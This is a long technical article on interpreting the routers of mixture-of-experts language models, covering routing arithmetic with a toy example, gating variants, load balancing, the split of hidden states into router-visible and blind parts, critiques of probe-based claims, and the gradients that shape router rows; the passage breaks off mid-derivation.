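# Interpreting the routers of mixture-of-experts language models

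## What a router computes and which of its numbers can be read

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a text-predicting neural network that keeps most of its parameters in many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each piece of text. A small learned component, the router, selects which experts run. This design lets engineers enlarge a model without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run it. For example, Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active at a time, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026). The design is now standard. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the ten top-ranked models with disclosed architectures were all mixtures of experts.

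Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes. Routers interest them because a router is usually a single matrix that selects a short list of experts to run. If that matrix showed what each expert is for, researchers would have labels for much of the model. Whether it does depends a good deal on which of the router's numbers they read, and papers on the subject do not always distinguish between those numbers.

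### The layer around the router

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, its token embedding. Each layer in a stack then computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running vector is called the token's hidden state, or the residual stream. It has 2,048 entries in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba that researchers often study.

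In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The network takes inner products of the token's hidden state with a large set of learned vectors and passes the results through a nonlinear function. It uses the outputs to weight a second set of learned vectors, and the weighted sum is the update to the hidden state.

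An MoE layer replaces this one feed-forward network with N smaller or equal-sized ones, called experts, and puts a router in front. The experts have the same shape, but each has its own parameters. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) introduced the sparse version, in which most experts are not run for any given token, and used it in recurrent networks with up to thousands of experts. In current models N is more often in the tens or hundreds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts per layer and runs 4 for each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 and runs 8, and Kimi K2 has 384 and runs 8.

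### One routing step

The model first normalises the hidden state. Most current models divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiply each entry by a learned gain, which gives a vector x. The division scales all the scores by the same factor, so it cannot change their order in a router without a bias. The gains can change the order because they scale some coordinates more than others, so any comparison of the router matrix with an unnormalised hidden state has to account for them.

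Next come the scores. The router is a matrix W with one row per expert. Row i, written rᵢ, yields the router logit of expert i:

zᵢ = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

To score expert i, the router multiplies matching entries of row i of the weight matrix W and the hidden state x, adds up the products, and adds a learned bias bᵢ if the model has one. For all experts at once, this is z = Wx + b. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this single linear map as the standard form in modern open-weight MoE models.

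The layer keeps the k experts with the highest logits (top-k selection) and ignores the rest. A softmax then turns the surviving logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, the routing weights:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), with j running over the selected experts

Each selected expert Eᵢ receives the whole of x. The layer sums their outputs, weighted by the routing weights pᵢ: y = Σᵢ pᵢ Eᵢ(x). It then adds y to the hidden state.

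A toy case makes this concrete. Take a hidden state with three entries and a router with four rows and no bias:

- expert 1: (2, 0, 0)
- expert 2: (1, 1, 0)
- expert 3: (0, 2, 0)
- expert 4: (−1, 0, 0)

For the hidden state (1, 0.5, 3), the logits are 2, 1.5, 1 and −1. With k = 2, experts 1 and 2 run. Their routing weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so the layer outputs 0.62 times expert 1's output plus 0.38 times expert 2's. Experts 3 and 4 contribute nothing, although expert 3's logit is only 0.5 below expert 2's.

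In this recipe, only the differences between logits affect which experts run and with what weights. Adding the vector (0, 0, 1) to every row raises all four logits by 3, but the same two experts run with the same weights. Part of every row is therefore arbitrary, so *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) subtracts the average row from each row before any other analysis.

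### Variants that affect a reading

Some models apply the softmax to all N logits and then select experts. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the same experts are selected, but their weights can differ. If the model rescales the selected weights to sum to 1, they are identical to those from the recipe above. The algorithm in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) omits the rescaling, so the selected weights sum to less than 1. The logits of unselected experts then still affect the output, because they are in the softmax's denominator.

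The Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the softmax altogether. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) each logit goes through a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 without reference to the other experts, and the model then normalises over the selected ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) swaps the sigmoid for the square root of the softplus function, log(1 + exp(z)). The toy logits come out as follows under each rule (experts 1 and 2 run every time):

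| Rule | Weight of expert 1 | Weight of expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the selected experts | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Softmax over all experts, no rescaling | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Sigmoid, normalised over the selected experts | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Square root of softplus, normalised the same way | 0.53 | 0.47 |

A routing weight of 0.5 need not reflect the same degree of preference in two different models. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves softmax weights unchanged, but it can change sigmoid weights. With a sigmoid, adding 3 to every logit doesn't change which experts are selected, but it makes their two weights nearly equal.

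Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the logits are, so the router's numbers contain no information about when they run. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and 64 routed experts. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) studies a Gemma 4 model from Google with one shared expert and 128 routed experts. Qwen3 has no shared experts.

The logits do not always determine which experts are selected. Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to them before picking the top k. DeepSeek-V3 restricts each token to experts on at most four groups of machines, to save communication, so an expert with a high score can be passed over because its group was not chosen. DeepSeek-V4 drops that restriction, but in its first few MoE layers a fixed hash function of the token's identity assigns the experts, so those layers have no learned router to read.

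### Load balancing

Without a corrective, routers tend to send nearly everything to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed this in 2017 and explained that the imbalance reinforces itself, because a favoured expert trains faster and the router then favours it more. The older method of balancing the load is to add a penalty to training, called an auxiliary load-balancing loss. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) gives the common form, which is proportional to Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ, where fᵢ is the share of token assignments that expert i received in a batch and Pᵢ is the average probability that a softmax over all experts gave it. The loss penalises the probabilities of the busiest experts most, so training pushes them down. It sends gradients to every router row, so it changes even the rows of experts that did not run.

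Bias-based balancing gives each expert an offset instead of training the router matrix to balance the load. The layer uses the offsets to pick the top k experts but not to compute their routing weights. After every training step, an expert's offset goes down by a fixed amount if the expert received too many tokens and up by the same amount if it received too few. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) compares this method with an auxiliary loss in two softmax-routed models. The models predicted text about equally well (perplexity, where lower is better, was 9.599 with offsets and 9.604 with the loss), but a measure of overload on the busiest expert was 0.027 with offsets and 0.937 with the loss. DeepSeek-V3 combines offsets with a very weak auxiliary loss within each sequence, so its router rows still receive some balancing gradients.

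Because of these offsets, the matrix rows and the hidden state may not be enough to predict which experts run. Under DeepSeek-V3's rule, the toy experts score 0.88, 0.82, 0.73 and 0.27, so without offsets experts 1 and 2 would run. An offset of 0.1 raises expert 3 to 0.83, just above expert 2, so experts 1 and 3 run instead, with weights 0.55 and 0.45. An ordinary learned bias inside the logit is easier to handle because it affects both the selection and the weights.

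### Rows, scores and selections

The router rows are parameters, so they are the same for every text once training ends. In the toy router, they consist of twelve numbers. The logits and routing weights depend on the token and its context. A token's routing vector concatenates these values across all experts, in one layer or several. The expert selection is coarser, since it is only a set such as {1, 2}, with no order or magnitudes.

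Papers don't consistently distinguish the router's parameters from the multiplier it computes for each token. Bistras and Johnson call the multiplier a "router weight", whereas Ahrac and colleagues call the matrix "router weights" and the multiplier a "routing weight". The DeepSeek-V3 report calls each row of the matrix a "centroid vector" and the multiplier a "gating value". Ahrac and colleagues' usage is the safest because it reserves "router weights" for parameters.

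A router's logits can change while its parameters stay fixed. If the toy router receives (0.5, 1, 3) instead of (1, 0.5, 3), its logits become 1, 1.5, 2 and −0.5, so experts 3 and 2 run. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) measures how much brief extra training shifts a model's use of each expert. Where the training altered the router, the paper compares the lengths of the router matrix's rows before and after. Some training methods leave that matrix frozen, so comparing rows would show no change. For those methods, the paper compares logits on the same text instead.

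Each step from hidden state to selection also discards information. The state (2, 1.5, 0) gives logits 4, 3.5, 3 and −2, which are very different from those of (1, 0.5, 3), but it leads to the same selection and weights. With four experts and k = 2, there are only six possible selections. GPT-OSS-20B can choose among 35,960 sets of four experts in each of its 24 layers, which is at most about 15 bits per layer. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, trained a decoder on only these sets and recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Selections can therefore carry a lot of information about the text, although the expert numbers alone don't explain what the experts do.

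### Why the router looks easy, and the tools for reading it

The router is an attractive part of a language model to interpret because it is linear and small, and it determines which experts run. Because it is linear, each logit is exactly the sum of contributions from single coordinates of the hidden state. For example, expert 2's logit of 1.5 is 1 from the first coordinate plus 0.5 from the second. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a layer's router has 128 × 2,048 parameters, about 262,000, while the layer's experts have about 604 million, roughly 2,300 times as many. Yoon and colleagues changed the success rates of Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics-competition problems by retraining only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters.

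A row is a list of 2,048 unlabeled numbers. Researchers mostly use three tools to work out what they mean.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). In the toy router, row 1 has a similarity of 0.71 with row 2, 0 with row 3, and −1 with row 4. The similarity of two random vectors with 2,048 entries is nearly always within a few hundredths of 0, so even a modest value can be meaningful. Logits also depend on the lengths of the rows, which cosine similarity ignores. The hidden state (1, 0.5, 3) is slightly closer in direction to row 2 (0.33) than to row 1 (0.31), but expert 1 gets the higher logit because its row is longer.

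A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the text. Ye and colleagues, for instance, trained probes to predict a token's language, identity and position from parts of the hidden state. If a probe succeeds on fresh examples, the information is present in the vector, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of properties in advance. This network learns to rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a much larger dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable concept, but someone has to confirm the match by looking at the texts that activate the feature. Good reconstruction does not prove that the features match concepts. Bistras and Johnson report how well their dictionaries rebuild the outputs of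 experts, but state that they have not tested whether the features mean anything to a person.

Sparse autoencoders rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the disputed assumption that models store concepts as directions in the hidden state. *RouterInterp* (2026), by Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, argues that the assumption suits routers well, because a router is a linear map and can respond only to linearly accessible information, whatever else the hidden state may contain in nonlinear form.

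## What a linear router can and cannot see in the hidden state

Besides missing nonlinear information, a linear router is unaffected by most directions in the hidden state. The router matrix alone determines which directions have no effect on the logits, so a researcher can identify them exactly without running the model on any text. Learning what information is encoded in these directions, or in the ones that do affect the logits, takes experiments, and their results are easy to overinterpret.

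### Splitting the hidden state in two

In the toy router, whose rows are (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), every row has a zero as its third entry, so the third coordinate of the hidden state has no effect on the logits. The states (1, 0.5, 3) and (1, 0.5, −3) both get the logits 2, 1.5, 1 and −1, although they differ in their third entry, the largest in magnitude.

A trained router has no such convenient column of zeros, but it still has invisible directions, because it has far fewer rows than the hidden state has coordinates, and N rows span at most N dimensions. Ye and colleagues locate those dimensions with a singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that writes the router matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of hidden states. The diagonal entries of Σ, called singular values, measure how strongly the logits respond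 to each of those vectors, and U spreads each response over the experts. Ye and colleagues discard the columns of V whose singular value is zero and then split the hidden state:

x_vis = VVᵀx

x_blind = x − VVᵀx

The visible part is the projection of x onto the span of the router rows, and the blind part is the remainder. Every row lies in that span, so WVVᵀ = W and Wx_blind = Wx − Wx = 0. The visible part therefore gives the same logits as the whole state.

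For the toy router, the singular values are 2.57, 2.09 and 0. The first two columns of V, (0.85, 0.53, 0) and (−0.53, 0.85, 0), span the plane of the first two coordinates, so the state (1, 0.5, 3) splits into a visible part (1, 0.5, 0) and a blind part (0, 0, 3).

The visible part has at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions (about 6%) in Qwen3-30B-A3B and at most 32 of 2,880 (about 1%) in GPT-OSS-20B. Ye and colleagues call the visible part the control signal and the blind part the content. Each selected expert receives all of x and processes both parts, so the algebra does not establish the separate roles that these names suggest.

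### Only differences between rows matter

Adding one vector to every row left the toy router's selection and weights unchanged. The same holds for any vector c in any softmax router without balancing offsets, because the logit of expert i becomes

(rᵢ + c) · x = zᵢ + c · x

The extra term c · x is the same for every expert, so it doesn't change the top-k set. In the softmax, the factor exp(c · x) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The difference in logits, zᵢ − zⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) · x, therefore determines the choice between two experts, and it depends on their rows only through the difference rᵢ − rⱼ.

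Adding the same vector to every row can greatly change the cosine similarities between rows without changing the routing. Adding (5, 5, 0) to the toy rows gives (7, 5, 0), (6, 6, 0), (5, 7, 0) and (4, 5, 0). For the state (1, 0.5, 3), all four logits rise by 7.5, and experts 1 and 2 still run with weights 0.62 and 0.38. But the cosine of rows 1 and 3 rises from 0 to 0.95, and that of rows 1 and 4 rises from −1 to 0.96. Someone relying on the raw cosines would conclude that the first router's experts are varied and the second's are near-duplicates, even though the two matrices route every possible token identically.

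Subtracting the average row from every row removes the ambiguity, because both matrices then have the same centred rows. Rows 1 and 3 become (1.5, −0.75, 0) and (−0.5, 1.25, 0), with a cosine of −0.75. Centring also makes the rows sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of experts. This average is −0.33 for four experts, but only −0.008 for 128, so the effect hardly matters there.

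Centring also affects which directions count as visible. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, by Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, decomposes the centred matrix, whose rows span at most N − 1 dimensions. In the four models they examined, the rows spanned exactly N − 1 (such as 63 for OLMoE's 64 experts), and those dimensions reproduced every top-k set. Ye and colleagues decompose the uncentred matrix, which can count one direction too many. If we add (0, 0, 1) to every row of the toy matrix, the rows span all three dimensions and the blind part disappears, although the third coordinate still doesn't affect which experts run.

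The invariance fails for sigmoid gates with balancing offsets. A sigmoid compresses large logits, so a common shift shrinks the gaps between scores while the offsets keep their size. For example, under DeepSeek-V3's rule with an offset of 0.05 on expert 3, the original toy rows give expert 3 a score of 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.78, below expert 2's 0.82, so experts 1 and 2 run. Adding (5, 5, 0) to each row brings all the sigmoid scores close to 1, and the offset then puts expert 3 first, so experts 1 and 3 run. The average row therefore affects routing in such a model, and an analysis that subtracts it loses information about routing. The invariance still holds when offsets are added to softmax scores, because the softmax has already cancelled the shift.

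Training can also determine the average row in models where it has no effect on routing. Some developers add a router z-loss, which *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) describes as a penalty on the log-normaliser, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For the toy state, adding (5, 5, 0) to each row raises this quantity from 2.7 to 10.2, so a z-loss would discourage the change. The average row of a trained router may therefore reflect how its developers kept the logits small, not what the experts are for.

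### How the blind part gets in through normalisation

Because Wx_blind = 0, the blind part of the router's input adds nothing to the logits directly. But the model first divides the hidden state by its root mean square (RMS), which includes the blind part, so a large blind part shrinks all the logits.

In the table, (1, 0.5, h₃) is the toy state before normalisation, all learned gains are 1, and only the blind coordinate h₃ varies.

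| h₃ | RMS | Logits of experts 1, 2 and 3 | Weights of experts 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 3.10, 2.32, 1.55 | 0.68, 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 1.08, 0.81, 0.54 | 0.57, 0.43 |
| 30 | 17.33 | 0.12, 0.09, 0.06 | 0.51, 0.49 |

The same two experts run every time, but a larger blind part of the hidden state makes their weights more equal. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out the same dependence in working models, where a larger MoE layer output also increases the denominator that rescales the whole vector.

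In a router with a learned bias, the blind part can change which experts are selected, because the bias is added after normalisation and does not shrink with the rest of the logit. If expert 3 has a bias of 0.5, its logit at h₃ = 0 is 2.05, less than expert 2's 2.32, so experts 1 and 2 run. At h₃ = 3, expert 3's logit is 1.04 and expert 2's is 0.81, so experts 1 and 3 run. GPT-OSS-20B adds a bias at this point, according to Nuriyev and Kulp. Ye and colleagues say that the blind part cannot influence expert selection in six models, including GPT-OSS-20B. This is right for the direction of the normalised vector, but their formulas describe the unnormalised residual stream, for which it is only approximately right in GPT-OSS-20B. They do not measure how often the blind part changes the selection there.

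### Routers favour the largest coordinates

Ye and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. For each coordinate of the hidden state, they computed its average absolute value over tokens and the average absolute value of the router's weights on it. The two correlate at about 0.6 on average. They also trained logistic regressions to predict the top-scoring expert from the 2% of coordinates with the largest average absolute values, and compared these with regressions trained on a random 2%. The ranges below cover every fourth layer, since they report only those.

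| Model | Most dimensions the router can see | Correlation | Accuracy, largest 2% | Accuracy, random 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 of 2,048 | 0.46–0.87 | 47–61% | 1–3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 of 2,880 | 0.22–0.56 | 57–78% | 4–6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 of 4,096 | 0.11–0.63 | 31–41% | 1–2% |
| OLMoE | 64 of 2,048 | 0.67–0.82 | 48–57% | 2–3% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 62 of 1,536 | 0.22–0.83 | 37–72% | 2–6% |
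| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 of 2,048 | 0.63–0.81 | 50–60% | 2% |

These results are informative, since nothing in the linear algebra forces them. A coordinate contributes its value times its weight to a logit, so large coordinates would dominate even if the router weighted all coordinates equally. Training could have produced small weights on large coordinates to compensate. The correlation means that it mostly did the reverse. A plausible reason follows from the account of Ahrac and colleagues, in which the hidden states routed to an expert shape its router row. Each gradient for a row is a multiple of x, so the entries where x is large receive the largest gradients. (Optimisers such as Adam rescale the update for every parameter separately, which should weaken the effect.)

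The correlation does not explain the probes' success very well, though, since GPT-OSS-20B has some of the weakest correlations in the table but the best probe accuracy.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a tiny, high-magnitude subspace drives routing. However, their probes predict only the top expert, and the other selected experts depend on finer detail in the hidden state. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, removed the directions in which hidden states vary least and checked how the router's ranking of experts changed. The top expert mostly stayed the same, but with 1,200 of 2,048 directions kept, the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Many models run six or eight experts per token, so the low-variance directions affect a good part of the computation.

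*RouterInterp* found that sparse autoencoder features predicted routing better than the largest coordinates of each hidden state in every model tested. They also did better than the largest entries after a rotation to the principal components. All the probes were limited to the same number of active inputs.

### Why a good probe is not a cause

Ye and colleagues then trained separate probes on the visible and blind parts to predict the top expert in the same layer and in the next one.

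| Input to the probe | Top expert, same layer | Top expert, next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The probe's 99% accuracy is almost guaranteed by construction, because the logits are a linear function of the visible part of the hidden state. A linear probe that learned the router matrix would be right nearly every time. This result therefore confirms little more than that the decomposition was computed correctly.

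The 67% is more interesting, because the blind part adds nothing to any logit in that layer. The blind part predicts the top expert because the two parts are correlated across real text. Suppose the toy model's hidden states always had a third coordinate equal to the first minus the second. A probe on the third coordinate alone could then predict whether expert 2 outscores expert 3, since that depends on the same difference, but editing the third coordinate would not change the ranking. Ye and colleagues call the blind part's link with routing in its own layer purely correlative.

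The same reasoning weakens the paper's claim that the largest 2% of coordinates are "causally sufficient" to drive routing. The evidence is a probe accuracy of 31–78%, but a probe on the part of the hidden state that the router cannot see reaches 67%, even though that part has no causal role in routing. A direct test would set the other 98% of coordinates to zero, or to their averages, and run the model's own router on the result.

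The visible part predicts the next layer's choice with 35% accuracy, whereas a uniform guess would be right less than 1% of the time among 128 experts and about 3% among 32. It therefore has more information about that choice than Ye and colleagues suggest when they say it has almost none. The blind part does better, at 65–75%, but this is partly because it is larger. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it has at least 1,920 dimensions, while the visible part has at most 128. A fairer comparison would use a random 128-dimensional slice of the blind part.

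### How much of the hidden state carries over

Ye and colleagues infer from these numbers that each layer's experts turn information its router cannot read into the next layer's control signal. The same probe results could also arise without this conversion. Layers only add to the hidden state, so the next router may just be reading a different part of a vector that has hardly changed.

*Communicate the Change* (2026) finds that the hidden state changes little between adjacent MoE layers, especially in deep models. In deep models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, the inputs to adjacent MoE layers have an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and a simple predictor that scales and shifts each coordinate recovers over 80% of the variance in the later input. In models with 30 layers or fewer, it recovers 60–73%. Engineers use this similarity to load experts into memory early. In Mixtral-8x7B, an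 older model with eight experts per layer, *HOBBIT* (2024) predicted the next layer's top expert from the current layer's router input with 96% accuracy on average. That input exists before the current layer's experts run. The blind part in the probes of Ye and colleagues also exists before then, so whatever it predicts about the next layer cannot depend on those experts' outputs.

Ye and colleagues also report that the blind part keeps a cosine similarity of 0.75–0.90 from one layer to the next, while the visible part changes much more, which they describe as rotation. Some of this contrast would appear even if the hidden state did not change at all, because every layer has its own router matrix and hence its own visible subspace. For a state with 2,048 entries and two unrelated routers with 128 rows each, the expected cosine between the state's visible parts under the two routers is about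 128/2,048, or 0.06, and between its blind parts about 0.94. The measurement therefore mostly shows that adjacent routers have different visible subspaces, which is a reason not to compare router rows across layers as if they shared a coordinate system.

Labzin and colleagues tried to find a coordinate system shared across layers. They took the visible coordinates of the same tokens at every layer and computed, for each layer, the rotation that brings them closest together. A single linear rule for predicting the next layer's visible coordinates explained 3–22% of their variance before this alignment and 39–71% after it, depending on the model. The visible signal therefore persists between layers to a considerable extent, but in different coordinates.

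To control for unequal size, they also compared the visible part with an equally large set of principal components, the directions in which the hidden state varies most. The principal components were easier to predict one layer ahead (81–86% of variance explained in three models and 79% in OLMoE, against 37–54% for the visible part). But decoders trained on them recovered only 41–80% of the selected experts, compared with about 99% or more for decoders trained on the visible part. The next-layer probes mix smoothness across layers with relevance to routing, which is a different property.

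### Changing the routing instead of predicting it

Ye and colleagues suggest perturbing the visible part to steer expert selection while leaving the content intact. However, the experts receive the visible part too. Changing the state from (1, 0.5, 3) to (0.5, 1, 3) makes the toy router select experts 2 and 3, but both experts then process a different vector. Any change in the output could come from the new experts or from their new input.

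Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, avoid this by adding a constant to a chosen expert's logit without changing the hidden state. In 16 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they promoted the experts to which Chinese words about religion are most often routed, while the model continued neutral English prompts. English religion words became 7.1 times as probable as when they promoted random experts. The absolute change was small (from about 0.1% to 0.8%), and the generated text hardly changed. The intervention was also strong, raising the promoted expert's routing weight to about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for a natural top expert. At a weight near the natural one, the probability still rose to about 3.5 times its normal value, but at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect vanished. So the identity of the selected experts has a causal effect of its own. However,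 removing one naturally selected expert from one layer did not reliably lower the probability, so it is unclear how much the model normally depends on any particular choice.

In *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) ran each model twice on the same medical questions, with and without a worked example in the prompt. To compare the two sources of change, they split the change in every MoE layer's output into a routing term (the same hidden state with different routing weights) and a content term (the same routing weights with a different hidden state). Injecting the routing term into three models changed 3.1–4.0% of their next-token choices, less than half the effect of the worked example. Random vectors of the same length had 58–74% as much effect as the routing term. The content term had 5.6 to 80 times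 the effect of random vectors of its own length, so its direction matters far more than the routing term's. The content term includes changes in both the visible and the blind part of the hidden state, so it doesn't measure the blind part alone. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a visible difference in routing as the main difference in computation.

### Do similar hidden states explain similar routing?

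Wang and colleagues argue from the router's linearity that hidden-state similarity is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity in expert usage. They infer that specialisation comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, not from the routing mechanism.

Their main theorem limits how far apart the logits of two tokens can be. In its simplest form,

‖Wx − Wx′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of the router matrix. Their version is sharper because it uses only the directions in which hidden states vary most, plus a small remainder. In the toy router the largest singular value is 2.57. The states (1, 0.5, 3) and (0.5, 1, 3) are 0.71 apart, so their logits can differ by at most 1.82, and they actually differ by 1.50.

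Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on 16 web texts. For all pairs of tokens in the middle layer of five models, they plotted the distance between hidden states against the distance between logits. The points form a triangle because pairs with similar hidden states always have similar logits, but pairs with different hidden states sometimes do too. The same pattern holds for whole texts. Among 100 web texts and 100 mathematical ones, those with similar average hidden states used similar experts.

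This supports "sufficient", except that similar logits do not guarantee the same experts when a choice is close. The toy states (1, 0.99, 3) and (1, 1.01, 3) are almost identical, but the router selects experts 1 and 2 for the first and experts 2 and 3 for the second. Labzin and colleagues give the exact safety margin, which is half the gap between the logits of the last selected expert and the first rejected one. The selection cannot change if every logit moves by less than this margin.

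"Necessary" is wrong as stated, because different hidden states can produce the same logits. The states (1, 0.5, 3) and (1, 0.5, −3) differ only in the blind part. Their cosine similarity is −0.76, yet they get identical logits and run identical experts with identical weights. Normalisation does not separate them either, since they have the same length. The theorem cannot rule this out, because it sets only an upper limit on the distance between logits. Real token pairs with different hidden states and similar logits make up part of the wide side of the triangle, and Wang and colleagues themselves write that different hidden states can activate similar experts.

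A correct version of the claim is that two tokens get the same logits, up to a common shift, exactly when the visible parts of their hidden states agree under the centred router. But this only restates the definition of a linear map. "Necessary and sufficient to explain" could also be read charitably to mean that the decision depends only on the hidden state, which holds for any deterministic router, linear or not.

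Their second theorem assumes that every hidden state is a shared vector μ plus a token-specific part that averages to zero. When the logits are small, the softmax gives each of the N experts a probability of roughly 1/N plus 1/N times the deviation of its logit from the average logit. Averaging over tokens removes the token-specific parts, so any remaining imbalance between experts comes from μ. A balancing loss is therefore lowest when μ adds the same amount to every logit. In that case, μ can still count as visible in the uncentred decomposition of Ye and colleagues, even though it has no effect on which experts are chosen.

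Wang and colleagues find that the router gives less weight to the shared direction in the deeper layers of GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with a balancing loss. They do not find this in Trinity-Mini or Moonlight, which were trained without one. Those two models were also trained with a different optimiser, Muon, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

Even when hidden states explain routing, the routing patterns can be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues ran solutions by 60 models to 30 competition problems through three MoE models and recorded which experts processed them. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. In the late layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon used the same experts while the model was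 reading them, but their routing diverged once it began to write an answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that, during reading, the last layers were already preparing the stock opening of the model's reasoning, which is the same for every prompt.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, at most 127 of the 2,048 hidden-state dimensions in a layer can affect which experts run. Someone who understood those 127 could explain every expert selection in the layer without knowing anything about the other 1,921. The algebra therefore does not imply, as some researchers conclude, that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states.

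## How router rows form and how they cluster

The rows that define those 127 dimensions start as random vectors, so any structure in them comes from training. Training moves each row almost entirely along the hidden states that reach the router, which makes rows easier to explain than most language model parameters. They are also easy to misread, because they are usually compared by raw cosine similarity, which is sensitive to a component that has no effect on routing.

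### Why a row comes to reflect its expert's tokens

For every parameter, training computes the gradient of the loss (the model's prediction error) and moves the parameter a small step against it. Ahrac and colleagues derive this gradient for a router row. Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the layer's output y. The product g · Eᵢ(x) is negative if more of expert i's output would reduce the loss, and positive if it would increase it. When the softmax runs over the selected experts, the chain rule gives, for a selected expert i,

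∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ (g · Eᵢ(x) − g · y)

The logit is zᵢ = rᵢ · x, and its derivative with respect to the row is x. So

∂L/∂rᵢ = γᵢ x, with γᵢ = pᵢ (g · Eᵢ(x) − g · y)

The output y is the weighted average of the selected experts' outputs. Expert i's row therefore moves towards x if the expert did better on this token than that average, and away from x if it did worse. An unselected expert has a routing weight of zero, and a tiny change to its row would leave it at zero, so the row gets no gradient from the token.

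In the toy router, the state (1, 0.5, 3) selects experts 1 and 2 with weights 0.62 and 0.38. Suppose expert 1 helps, with g · E₁(x) = −1, and expert 2 hurts, with g · E₂(x) = 1. Then g · y = −0.24, γ₁ = −0.47 and γ₂ = 0.47. With a step size of 0.1, row 1 changes from (2, 0, 0) to (2.05, 0.02, 0.14) and row 2 from (1, 1, 0) to (0.95, 0.98, −0.14). Rows 3 and 4 don't change. For the same state, expert 1's weight rises from 0.62 to 0.81, and the third coordinate now affects routing for the first time.

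Over many steps, a row becomes its random starting point plus a weighted sum of the hidden states that its expert processed. Ahrac and colleagues describe the row as accumulating its expert's token history. The weights can be negative, as in the toy example, where the two selected rows moved by equal amounts in opposite directions. A row is therefore better understood as a contrast between tokens on which its expert did better than the other selected experts and tokens on which it did worse, rather than as an average of those tokens.

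The derivation is exact for plain gradient descent, but most developers train with AdamW, which rescales the update for each parameter separately and so changes its direction away from x. AdamW's momentum and weight decay can also move a row that has no current gradient. Ahrac and colleagues accept that under AdamW the shared history makes a link between rows and experts likely but not guaranteed.

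Whether unselected rows get zero gradient also depends on the order of operations. DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1 apply the softmax before selecting experts, according to *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024). If the model does not rescale the selected weights afterwards, an unselected expert j still appears in the softmax denominator, and its row gets the gradient −pⱼ (g · y) x. This is usually small because pⱼ is small.

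### How a balancing loss reaches every row

In the auxiliary load-balancing loss, Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ, expert i's share of the assignments, fᵢ, is a count, so it has no usable gradient. As *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains, the gradient flows through the average probability Pᵢ alone and fᵢ acts as a fixed weight. For a single token with probabilities pᵢ from a softmax over all N experts, the derivative with respect to logit j is, up to a constant,

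pⱼ (fⱼ − f̄), with f̄ = Σᵢ fᵢpᵢ

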